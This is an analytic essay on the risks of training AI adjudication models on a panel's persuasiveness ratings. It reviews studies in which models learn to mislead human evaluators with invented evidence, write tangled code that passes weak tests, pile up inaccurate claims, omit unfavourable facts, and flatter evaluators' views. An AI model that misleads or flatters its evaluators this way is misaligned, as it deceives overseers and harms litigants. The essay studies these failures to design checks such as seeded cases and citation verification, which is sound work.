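A panel's one advantage over a single grader is that its members can disagree. In the earlier example of 16 opinions with error variance 3, if the members' errors are independent, averaging ten members' ratings cuts the variance to 0.3 and raises the merit of the winning opinion from about 0.9 to about 1.5. If the members share the error, because they trained at similar law schools and admire the same style of argument, averaging leaves the variance at 3 and the merit at about 0.9, even with a hundred members.

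## What models learn when people reward persuasive argument

In the over-optimization experiments, AI models did all the grading. People might be harder to fool. To find out, researchers have to show people a model's arguments from before and after training, on questions with known answers. Few have done this. The experiments below use reading-comprehension questions, short computer programs, political issues and advertisements, and none of them involve judges reading legal opinions.

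### A long passage and three minutes to check it

The best-known experiment is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In its main task, a model answers questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. Each question has two possible answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model picks one and writes a short argument for it, so its output resembles a short judicial opinion, with a result and reasons that a reader can check against a text. Three to five people had already determined the correct answers after reading each passage without a time limit.

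Wen and colleagues trained Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning against two different reward models. The task-specific one had learned from people's judgments of arguments about questions of this kind. The general one had learned from ChatbotArena, a public website where users compare the answers of two chatbots.

Wen and colleagues then hired 35 readers through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. The readers judged outputs on 250 questions without knowing whether the outputs came from before or after training. For each question, they saw the passage and the model's answer and argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. The researchers had already dropped ten other recruits after a practice round, particularly those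 who agreed with the model blindly.

In a separate task, ten computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run the program on their own test cases.

| Setup | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
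| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accept as right. Wen and colleagues computed it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the increase. The model's accuracy hardly changed in any of the three setups. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

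Readers used the full three minutes both before and after the AI was trained, so laziness does not explain their additional mistakes. The increase was widespread rather than driven by a few gullible people. About 71 percent of readers made more mistakes after the AI was trained with the task-specific reward model, and 76 percent did with the general one.

Training removed visible flaws that had helped readers catch wrong answers. Before training, the model invented evidence that was often irrelevant or nonsensical, and readers noticed. After training, it still invented evidence, but the evidence looked like real support. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model produced what looked like quotations from the passage, full of figures on economic benefits, and a reader agreed because of the statistics. The untrained model also sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending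 the other, while the trained model stuck to its answer and made logical errors that were harder to see.

Training had a similar effect on programs. The model was rewarded for passing the two simplest test cases, because the students mostly wrote simple tests. After training, it wrote more tangled programs, so students had to rely on their tests instead of reading the code. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3 percent, and its clearer layout made the error easy to find.

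### What the reward model could not see

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll wanted to build on this work but ended up disputing it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), published in the ICLR blog track, they report that their retrained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time. They checked the original code to find out why.

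The code cut the passage to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the model. Around 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question, according to a check with GPT-4o. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage, as a table in the appendix of Wen and colleagues' paper shows. The model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognize one, so the main thing left to improve was how the argument sounded.

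The original paper's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the people whose ratings trained the task-specific reward model had not seen the whole story either. They reply that those people, unlike the reward model, had other aids for judging an argument.

The researchers repaired the setup with the general reward model by switching to Llama 3.1, which can read far longer texts, giving both models the full passage, and having the trained model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had stayed around 50 percent in the original setup. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passage accounts for most of the gain.

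They did not repeat the human study. They also did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, which produced the rise from 41.0 to 65.1 percent, or on the programs, where the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. So nobody knows whether the repaired model's wrong answers would also have become more convincing.

Suppose the false positive rate in the repaired setup had risen as it did in the original, from about 47 to 70 percent. On 1,000 questions, the untrained model would get 510 wrong, and readers would accept about 240 of those answers. The trained model would get 280 wrong, and readers would accept about 197. Readers would be misled less often overall but would find each remaining mistake harder to spot, so the improvement would be mixed for a court that relies on appeals to correct mistakes.

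Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment measured how strong that incentive is in ordinary training. I think they are right to doubt it.

 The human readings still stand as evidence of what happens when nothing in the training process can check an argument against its source.

Training for persuasion is most dangerous where evaluators cannot check the claims, because a model then gains as much from making up a convincing answer as from giving the right one. When evaluators can check the claims, giving the right answer is one of the easier ways to persuade them.

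### What the panel has on its desk

What a model learns from panel members' ratings probably depends more on whether they receive the briefs, the record and the cited cases with each opinion than on whether they know who wrote it.

| The panel member reads | Errors they can catch | Errors they will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| The opinion alone | Contradictions, weak logic, mistakes about law they know well | Invented facts, ignored arguments, misquoted cases |
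| The opinion and the briefs | Arguments and disputed facts that the opinion skips | Facts that neither side raised |
| The opinion, briefs and record | Misquoted testimony, overlooked documents | Cases that don't support the point |
| All of these and the cited cases | Most of the above, given enough time | Controlling cases that nobody cited |

An opinion might find that a tenant never gave written notice when the record contains an email giving it. A panel member who reads only the opinion would have no reason to doubt the finding. A lawyer would probably mention the email in the tenant's brief, but a tenant without a lawyer might not realize that it matters. Cheap AI adjudication is especially attractive for small disputes where people represent themselves, so reading the briefs will often be a poor substitute for reading the record.

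Giving the panel the record is practical for a one-off test. Volokh's version has ten cases and 110 opinions. If each record takes six hours to read, each panel member would spend 60 hours on records. Checking citations would take longer, about 370 hours per panel member at 20 citations per opinion and ten minutes per citation, or somewhat less if several opinions cite the same cases.

Training needs many more cases. Reading the records of 5,000 cases at six hours each would take 30,000 hours, or about fifteen years of full-time work for one person. A developer would be tempted to collect training ratings from people who read only the opinions, and to use the full record only in the final test. That would recreate the problem Chandna and colleagues found, because the model would learn throughout training to persuade readers who couldn't check its opinions against the record.

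Giving readers the full record also helps little if they don't have time to read it. Wen and colleagues gave their readers the full passage but only three minutes, and reading it at an ordinary speed would have taken about fifteen.

The reward model also needs the record. If the panel members read the record but the reward model receives only the opinions, it can learn that panel members dislike invented facts without being able to identify them. It will then score opinions by signs that usually go with accuracy, such as exact dates and page references, which the AI judge can also invent.

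### More claims and more false ones

In the reading experiments, evaluators tried to find the right answer. Political questions, like hard legal cases, often have no agreed right answer, but researchers can still check the factual claims made in arguments about them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. An AI model with web search then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and on a sample its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

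One of their methods is close to what a developer would do with a panel's ratings. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the other person's mind, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With two open Llama models, this increased the persuasive effect by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The manuscript accepted by *Science* reports the same gain and also gives the baseline of 7.3 points, so the models became about a third more persuasive.

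The loss of accuracy is small, but choosing among 12 replies is very light optimization compared with the millions of opinions that Volokh imagines Judge Robby generating. Commercial models gained less, about 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggest that these models' replies vary less, so choosing among them helps less.

The best predictor of persuasion was information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. It explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75 percent among commercial models. Asking a model to use facts and evidence worked better than asking it to tell stories or appeal to moral values, and much better than asking it to tailor its messages to the individual. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Selection by the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation,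 which at that rate would explain about a third of a point, so the reward model must have selected for other qualities as well.

When models made more claims, those claims also tended to be less accurate. In the conditions the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, models made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7 percent of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0 percent across all conditions. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

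Inaccuracy seems more like a byproduct of making many claims than a cause of persuasion. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were not more persuasive.

If true and false claims persuade equally well, a developer who wants accurate opinions should be able to remove the false ones without losing much persuasiveness. But training on persuasiveness ratings alone won't remove them. The ratings give the reward model no basis for scoring true claims higher, and a model rewarded for supplying more facts will supply whatever claims it can generate, true or false.

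By contrast, training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations barely changed their persuasiveness but raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points. This is somewhat reassuring about systems like the American Arbitration Association's, which learn mostly from past awards.

Readers of a legal opinion, unlike the people in these conversations, cannot get replies to their objections. A 200-word written message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model was 41 percent more persuasive than the message. But a legal opinion is much longer than 200 words and has room for far more claims.

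### Training on an audience's approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models on an audience's choices rather than only selecting replies. Two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people, who picked the message they preferred from each pair. Each model then learned to imitate the winning messages. In a second version, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

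GPT-4o checked the messages against the product descriptions, biographies and articles they were based on. Posts from the trained Qwen model beat those from the untrained one in up to 57.5 percent of comparisons, but the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent (from about 17 to 49 of 1,024). Some of the invented details were minor. One post put the death toll of a bombing at 80, when the figure in the article was at least 78. A pitch for a watch case described it as soft silicone, although the material wasn't in the product description.

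Other increases are small in absolute terms. With the second method, the share of Llama's sales pitches containing misrepresentation rose by 14 percent, but only from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, or about three more pitches in 1,024. Repeated checks of the same pitches from the untrained model differed by more than that.

Misconduct fell in some cases. After training, Llama's social media posts became more popular with the audience, while the share containing disinformation dropped from 7.78 percent to 6.64 percent with one training method and 5.53 percent with the other. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of life stories. Populist rhetoric and misrepresentation rose again, by an average of 19 and 18 percent respectively. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and harmful encouragement in social media posts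 fell slightly.

Training on approval therefore doesn't always make a model less honest. The effect depends on the audience and the task. These audiences saw only the messages, so they could not penalize an invented detail for contradicting the source. A panel that checks page references and penalizes wrong ones could push a model towards accuracy.

The audience was also simulated, but El and Zou tested one result on people. Participants who compared pairs of product descriptions preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 percent), close to the result with the simulated audience.

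### Misleading with true statements

An opinion can also mislead without containing a false sentence. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow gave the standard example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). A prosecutor wants to convict as many defendants as possible, but only 30 percent are guilty. The judge wants to decide correctly and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to run but must report its result truthfully, and the judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

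With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because guilt is only 30 percent likely. With a perfect investigation, the judge convicts the guilty 30 percent. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The probability that an incriminated defendant is guilty is

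0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5

which is just enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants, although everyone knows that only 30 percent are guilty.

The judge gets 70 cases in 100 right, the same number as by acquitting everyone without hearing any evidence, so only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation. This happens even though nobody has lied and the judge has made no error of reasoning.

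*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) summarizes the general theory. The persuader can choose how the listener's beliefs vary from case to case, but their average must equal the listener's initial belief. Here the judge ends up 50 percent sure of guilt in 60 percent of cases and certain of innocence in the rest, which averages to the initial 30 percent (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). Within that limit, revealing part of the truth often persuades better than revealing all of it or none.

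An adjudication model makes a similar choice when it decides which parts of the record to include in an opinion. It might accurately quote two emails that help the landlord and leave out a third that helps the tenant. The panel is in a weaker position than the judge in the example, who knew how the prosecutor had chosen the evidence. A panel member who assumes the opinion describes the record fairly could be misled more often than that judge.

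Cheng and You also show that models can learn to persuade in a setting based on this theory. They used reinforcement learning to train a small, 3-billion-parameter Llama model to change another AI model's stance. It became much more persuasive, and the improvement carried over to AI listeners it had not trained against. All the listeners were AI models, so the experiment doesn't show how well the same strategies would work on people.

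### Whether experienced judges would resist

Volokh trusts retired judges to see through manipulation because they have spent decades listening to skilled advocates. The closest recent evidence is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), in which AI systems and people tried to change the views of 4,055 British participants on policy questions in text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues and had paid time to research them.

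The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further. Coaching didn't close the gap, even though the debaters could practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. In the first two studies, the researchers assessed 275 people individually and estimated none of them to be more persuasive than the AI.

The experts in this study did the persuading, and their audience were ordinary survey participants, so the results don't show how retired judges would react. But the AI systems were more persuasive than the best human advocates the researchers could recruit, which weakens the assumption that experience with human advocates is enough preparation.

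The participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The AI's lead over human persuaders was a little smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

A judge's professional experience might help a great deal in spotting bad legal reasoning or appeals to sympathy, but it helps less with facts. Even a panel member with thirty years on the bench cannot know whether a witness said what the opinion quotes without checking the transcript.

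The AI no longer did better than the coached debaters when Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited it to human length and speed. Without those limits, it wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The limits cut its claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Human judges might not be at the same disadvantage, because they can take weeks over an opinion and make it as long as they like. Limiting length in the persuasion test would still be a sensible precaution, because it would stop a program from winning by making more claims than anyone will check.

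The timing of the rating matters too. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. A panel member who rates an opinion right after reading it does so when its effect is near its strongest. Asking panel members to rate the opinion again a month later, perhaps after they have discussed the case with colleagues, would give a more conservative measure.

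### Checks that do not depend on ratings

A developer can test some parts of an opinion without measuring how persuasive it is, and citations are the easiest place to start. Software can check whether a cited case exists and whether a quotation matches the text. A citator, a database that tracks how later courts have treated a decision, can flag cases that have lost their authority. Checking whether a case supports the point is harder to automate, so a lawyer should review at least a random sample.

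The same method works for facts. If every factual statement must cite a page of the record, software can confirm that the page exists and contains the quoted words. This check would have caught the invented quotations in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but it would not catch the missing email in the landlord's case, because every quotation in that opinion is accurate.

Seeded cases can catch omissions. A test designer plants a detail that settles a realistic dispute, such as a filing date two days after the deadline or a signed waiver in an appendix. The rest of the record can favor the other side. Lawyers who know about the detail agree on the result, so the designer can count how often the model reaches that result and how often its opinion mentions the detail. Volokh already proposes testing fact-finding with cases that have known answers, and seeded cases extend the idea to applying the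 law.

The number of seeded cases needed is manageable. If a model makes no mistakes in 100 of them, its true error rate on such cases is probably below 3 percent, because a model with a 3 percent error rate would judge all 100 correctly only about one time in twenty.

The developer can also use seeded cases to test the panel, by showing its members opinions for the wrong side, some written before training and some after, and comparing the false positive rates. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 41 to 65 percent, the developer would need about 65 independent ratings for each set of opinions. A rise from 20 to 30 percent would take about 290 for each. Several ratings of the same opinion provide less information than the same number spread over different cases.

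Wen and colleagues also looked for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. The method they adapted had detected deliberately planted misbehavior almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on their own trained model. A detector built for deliberate deception may therefore fail to detect a model that has merely learned what convinces people.

When the model was instead rewarded for correct answers, it became more accurate and misled readers far less often when it was wrong. However, its explanations of the passages were generally unconvincing, and readers often answered that they were unsure. An AI judge has to explain itself to the losing party, so a developer can't ignore persuasiveness entirely. One compromise is to reject any opinion that fails the citation and record checks, train for the right result on seeded cases, and use the panel's ratings only to choose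 among the opinions that remain.

The developer would have to keep some seeded cases secret and replace them regularly, since a model trained on too many late filings may learn only to look for late filings. Seeded cases also cover only disputes with a clear answer, so in hard cases the panel still has to choose between opinions that pass the citation and record checks.

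## Learning to agree with the panel's known views

An opinion can quote the record accurately and cite only good law but still decide for the wrong side. Many cases depend on how to read a statute, which no database lookup can settle. Panel members have views on such questions, and retired judges have usually published theirs. A model trained on the panel's ratings can raise its score by reaching the results its members already favor.

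AI researchers use the term sycophancy for favoring a conclusion because the evaluator holds it or seems to hold it. Sycophancy can develop without anyone intending it. It starts when evaluators give somewhat higher ratings to conclusions they agree with. The reward model then scores such conclusions higher, and the model in training produces more of them. If that model's input contains clues to what the evaluators think, it also learns to use those clues.

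When an adjudication model flatters a panel, it harms a litigant who has probably never heard of the panel, whereas a flattering chatbot gives bad advice to a user who partly invited it.

### Seven purposivists and three textualists

Suppose a statute gives tenants 30 days to contest an eviction notice, and a tenant who was in hospital files on day 33. Textualists, who hold to the ordinary meaning of a statute's words, would say she is late. Purposivists, who read a statute in light of the legislature's goals, might say the legislature wanted tenants to get a fair hearing, so the days in hospital don't count. But the state's highest court has already ruled that no court may extend this deadline. A purposivist who knew of the ruling would accept that it binds lower courts, so the landlord should win.

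The panel has ten members, of whom seven favor purposive reading and three favor textual reading. Each member approves a congenial opinion with probability 0.8 and an uncongenial one with probability 0.4. Being correct adds 0.1, because some members remember the ruling. The expected approval rates are

incorrect purposive opinion = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

correct textual opinion = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.62

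A model that maximizes approval rules for the tenant. If the panel had seven textualists and three purposivists, the correct opinion would get 0.78 and the incorrect one 0.52, so the same model would rule for the landlord. Replacing one purposivist on the original panel with a textualist would be enough to change the result, since a panel of six textualists and four purposivists gives the correct opinion 0.66 and the incorrect one 0.64.

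The persuasion test would not catch this. Suppose the purposive and textual methods point to different results in 100 disputes, and each is correct in half of them. A human judge who decided every case correctly would score 0.78 when the purposive result is correct and 0.62 when the textual one is, for an average of 0.70. A model that always ruled purposively would be wrong in half the cases but would average 0.73, because it would score 0.78 when the purposive result is correct and 0.68 when it is not.

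These numbers are invented. If panel members were only 0.2 more likely to approve an opinion that matched their views, instead of 0.4, the seven-to-three majority would be worth 0.08, less than the 0.1 for being correct, and the landlord would win. The result therefore depends on how much evaluators reward agreement compared with accuracy, which researchers have measured for chatbots but not for judges reading opinions.

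### How much people reward agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) made sycophancy a standard topic. The researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared on 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the chance of an answer being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also preferred truthful answers.

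"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. The reward model scored a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistake above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer was still rated higher 45 percent of the time. An AI judge that reaches a result the panel dislikes would likewise have a better chance of a high rating if it explained the result fully.

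Some kinds of sycophancy became rarer when Sharma and colleagues used this reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, but other kinds became more common during reinforcement learning.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results. In their account, training increases agreement on questions where agreeing answers tend to score higher than correcting ones. They wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

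Their analysis also shows how a small advantage in the ratings can grow. Take the usual training objective, with its penalty β for moving away from the original model. If all opinions of the same kind get the same score, ideal training changes the odds of a wrong opinion to

new odds = old odds × exp(score gap / β)

In the eviction case, the wrong opinion leads by 0.06. The table shows how often the model would write it after training, depending on how often it did so before.

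| Wrong opinions before training | After light training (β = 0.1) | After heavy training (β = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 95% |
| 10% | 17% | 69% |
| 1% | 2% | 17% |

If a model was nearly certain of the right answer before training, it produces few wrong drafts for training to amplify. Such questions are therefore safer than close ones, though heavy training can still damage the model's answers to them.

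Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why people reward agreement. Raters may like an answer that supports the user, or they may share the user's belief. The second reason fits a legal panel better. A purposivist who approves the tenant's opinion finds its argument convincing partly because she already accepted the premises, not because she wants to support anyone.

They also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, which is to subtract a penalty from the score whenever the model agrees with a false view. To use it, a developer would need to know which of the panel's views are false in each case. That is feasible for seeded cases but much less so for the rest of the docket.

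### Evidence against blaming the ratings

Agreement is often the right response, and earlier studies didn't always separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded whether users' claims deserved agreement before checking which replies people preferred. In three large datasets, the preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The margin was often largest where the user was right.

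The datasets differed most on invalid moral claims. Visitors to Chatbot Arena favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited across five countries to represent diverse values slightly favored the less agreeable one. Ratings seem to depend a great deal on who the raters are and what instructions they receive. That is encouraging for a court, which can choose its panel and tell members to approve sound opinions they would not have written themselves. These results don't show whether retired judges can follow that instruction.

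*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) presents a stronger challenge. It measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open models, on three benchmarks. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy came from earlier stages, including training on example answers.

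These models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and may have learned some of their sycophancy from the larger, preference-trained models that wrote many of the example answers. Even so, the result gives developers reason to check for sycophancy before the panel rates any opinions. An adjudication model built on a general chatbot may already be sycophantic by then, and training a system only to imitate past awards does not guarantee that it will avoid the problem.

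Rewarding correct answers may not remove this tendency either. In one of the three models, agreement with users' opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, during the final training stage, which rewarded answers a program could verify. Training on seeded cases could make a model more accurate on deadlines but still likely to agree with the panel on questions of interpretation.

Ratings may still contribute to sycophancy in some cases. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main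 reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, the standard evaluations looked good and the users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went with the users' ratings. A court that relied on the persuasion test alone would also have no measure of sycophancy.

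### Current models and close cases

Newer models vary widely. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 240 short moral stories. Each model first judged whether the narrator had done wrong. A user then said, fairly confidently, that the opposite was true, and the model answered again. In a control, they removed only the user's sentence.

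The user's opinion made GPT-5 mini change its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than in the control. The increase was 25.5 points for Claude Sonnet 5, and the opinion had no effect on Claude Opus 5. A capable model can therefore avoid strong sycophancy, at least on this kind of question.

The user's opinion had a larger effect on difficult questions, a difference the averages don't show. Across ten of the models, the effect was about 40 points larger on stories where a model's answers had varied between attempts than on stories where it had always answered the same way. On the ten stories where Claude Sonnet 5's answers were closest to an even split, the user's opinion shifted its answers by about 92 points. If the same is true of legal cases, a model could look independent on an ordinary docket and still follow the panel in nearly every close case. Parties tend to settle the easy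 disputes, so courts see a disproportionate number of close ones.

A model's resistance to one kind of pressure is also a poor predictor of its resistance to another. Some models changed their verdicts when a user questioned the answer, others when a user stated the opposite view, and the rankings of the models under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated. If a model holds firm when a developer challenges a draft with "are you sure?", the developer still does not know how it would respond to a panel with known opinions.

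### What judges do and what they write

A panel's views about statutes are at least public, but its members can also have leanings they don't mention or don't notice, and a model could learn those too.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal that legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. In the case, a military commander appeals his conviction for aiding and abetting war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The question is whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his aid toward the crimes.

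The experiment varied the precedent in the file and the defendant's character. The precedent supported either affirming the conviction or reversing it. The defendant was either a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who mocked the tribunal. The designers thought the defendant's character had no legal bearing on the question. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations.

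The largest difference appeared when the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported his conviction. GPT-4o affirmed in all 25 runs, while only about 40 percent of the judges did. In the other three combinations, the model's rate of affirming was within 16 percentage points of the judges'. The judges responded to sympathy and showed no significant response to precedent, while GPT-4o did the opposite. Law students who took part in the same experiment behaved much more like GPT-4o than like the judges.

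No judge mentioned sympathy in the written reasons. Posner and Saran give this as one reason for not fine-tuning the model to resemble human judges, because the model would be unlikely to learn about a factor from published opinions that never mention it.

Training on persuasiveness ratings might teach an AI judge to agree with the panel's known views. Nobody has tried this, so the rest of this paragraph is an inference from the experiment. If judges lean toward reversing a sympathetic defendant's conviction, they may also find opinions that reverse it more persuasive. The reward model would be trained on the case file, the opinion and the rating, and could learn that reversals score better when the file describes a remorseful defendant. The judges would presumably still want to read legal reasons, so the trained model, like the judges in the experiment, would give legal reasons and not mention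 sympathy.

Whether this would happen depends on how judges rate opinions they disagree with. Suppose 60 percent of a panel would reverse the conviction, and members approve opinions at the rates in the eviction example. An opinion reversing the conviction scores 0.64. An opinion affirming it scores 0.56, or 0.66 with the 0.10 bonus for following the law, so the model narrowly affirms. With a bonus of 0.05, the model would reverse. The effect would be smaller if judges who would have voted to reverse also approved a careful opinion affirming the conviction, as they might.

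The study has other limits. Its 31 judges were split across four combinations, with only about eight in each group, and they had an hour to decide. The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so judges could depart from it. Posner and Saran note that remorse could be relevant if a judge took it as evidence about the defendant's state of mind. They reran the experiment on newer models, and the results of 12 of 14 runs were still closer to the students' than to the judges', although sympathy influenced some of the models.

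Posner and Saran do not conclude that GPT-4o was the better judge, because that would imply that law students are better judges than professionals, which few people believe. They think judges' willingness to depart from rules that lead to bad outcomes may be a strength. If so, training an AI on judges' ratings could pass on some practical wisdom.

But it could equally pass on prejudice, and the ratings would look the same. Volokh says AI judges could help courts avoid human failings such as favoring litigants with sympathetic but legally irrelevant life stories. Training on human judges' approval could bring back that favoritism in opinions that never mention it. Similarly, Posner and Saran expect that an AI that truly resembled human judges would follow nonlegal considerations in its decisions while giving strictly legal reasons. They find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting such a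 judge.

### When agreeing with the panel is legitimate

There is a serious argument for letting an AI judge match its panel's views, because legal facts, unlike chemical ones, can depend on what practitioners believe. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that what counts as law in a country depends on standards its officials accept. If most qualified lawyers in a jurisdiction interpret statutes according to their purpose, that may be the correct way to read them there, and a model that learns this approach from those lawyers has learned part of the jurisdiction's law.

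Volokh openly allows for this. He expects opinions to persuade textualists and purposivists differently, so he expects rival AI judges built on different philosophies. Politicians could choose among them, as they now choose among human nominees, or voters could elect the experts on the panel. He also suggests rerunning the test every few years so that the AI judges change as the panel's values do. If voters elect seven purposivists and get a purposive AI judge, the system has worked as he intended.

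This argument justifies choosing a judge for its philosophy, but not choosing the result in each case for its popularity. Suppose the seven purposivists also tend to sympathize with tenants. In one case the statute's purpose favors the tenant. In another, its purpose favors the landlord but its wording favors the tenant. A consistent purposivist rules for the tenant in the first case and the landlord in the second. A model trained to maximize the panel's ratings may rule for the tenant in both, relying on the statute's purpose in the first case and its wording in the second.

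Each of those opinions could be excellent, and a panel member who rates the persuasiveness of only one can't see the switch, because consistency can only be judged across several decisions. A developer could partly fix this by showing panel members several of the model's opinions on related questions and asking whether the same method explains them all.

A declared philosophy also helps the losing side. If a court announces that its AI judge reads statutes purposively, a landlord can argue within that method and appeal if the judge abandons it. Nobody can prepare an argument if the judge's rule is to decide however seven of the ten panel members would like. The decision in the eviction case is wrong even by the declared standard, because a purposivist is also bound by the highest court's ruling.

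Someone should also choose the philosophy deliberately. In the example, whether the tenant kept her home depended on who held one panel seat. If the developer recruited whichever retired judges were willing to work for the fee, then the AI judge's approach to statutes depends on who happened to accept.

Volokh observes that people would condemn a judge who admitted picking a result to please voters or the president. He thinks an AI judge would not be insincere in this way because it has no real views and no career to protect. That may be true of its motives, but a model trained on approval can still make the same decisions as a judge seeking reappointment, which would leave the litigants no better off.

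### Changing only the panel's views

A developer can test for this by choosing a set of cases, many of them close, and running each one twice. In one run, the model's instructions say that most of its reviewers favor purposive reading, and in the other, that most favor textual reading. Everything else stays the same, and each run starts fresh so that the model can't see its earlier answer. If the winner changes between runs, the model is responding to its reviewers rather than to the law.

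Volokh proposes a similar check for prejudice, in which the program decides the same case again with a witness's demographic traits changed. Here the developer changes the audience instead.

Models sometimes give different answers to identical questions, so the test needs a control:

effect = share of results that change with the panel's views − share that change on a plain rerun

If 30 of 200 results change when the panel's description changes, and 10 change on a plain rerun, the panel's views probably affected about 20 results, or 10 percent. The changes should also mostly go in the direction of the stated views. A third version that doesn't describe the panel would show which description moves the model from its usual answer.

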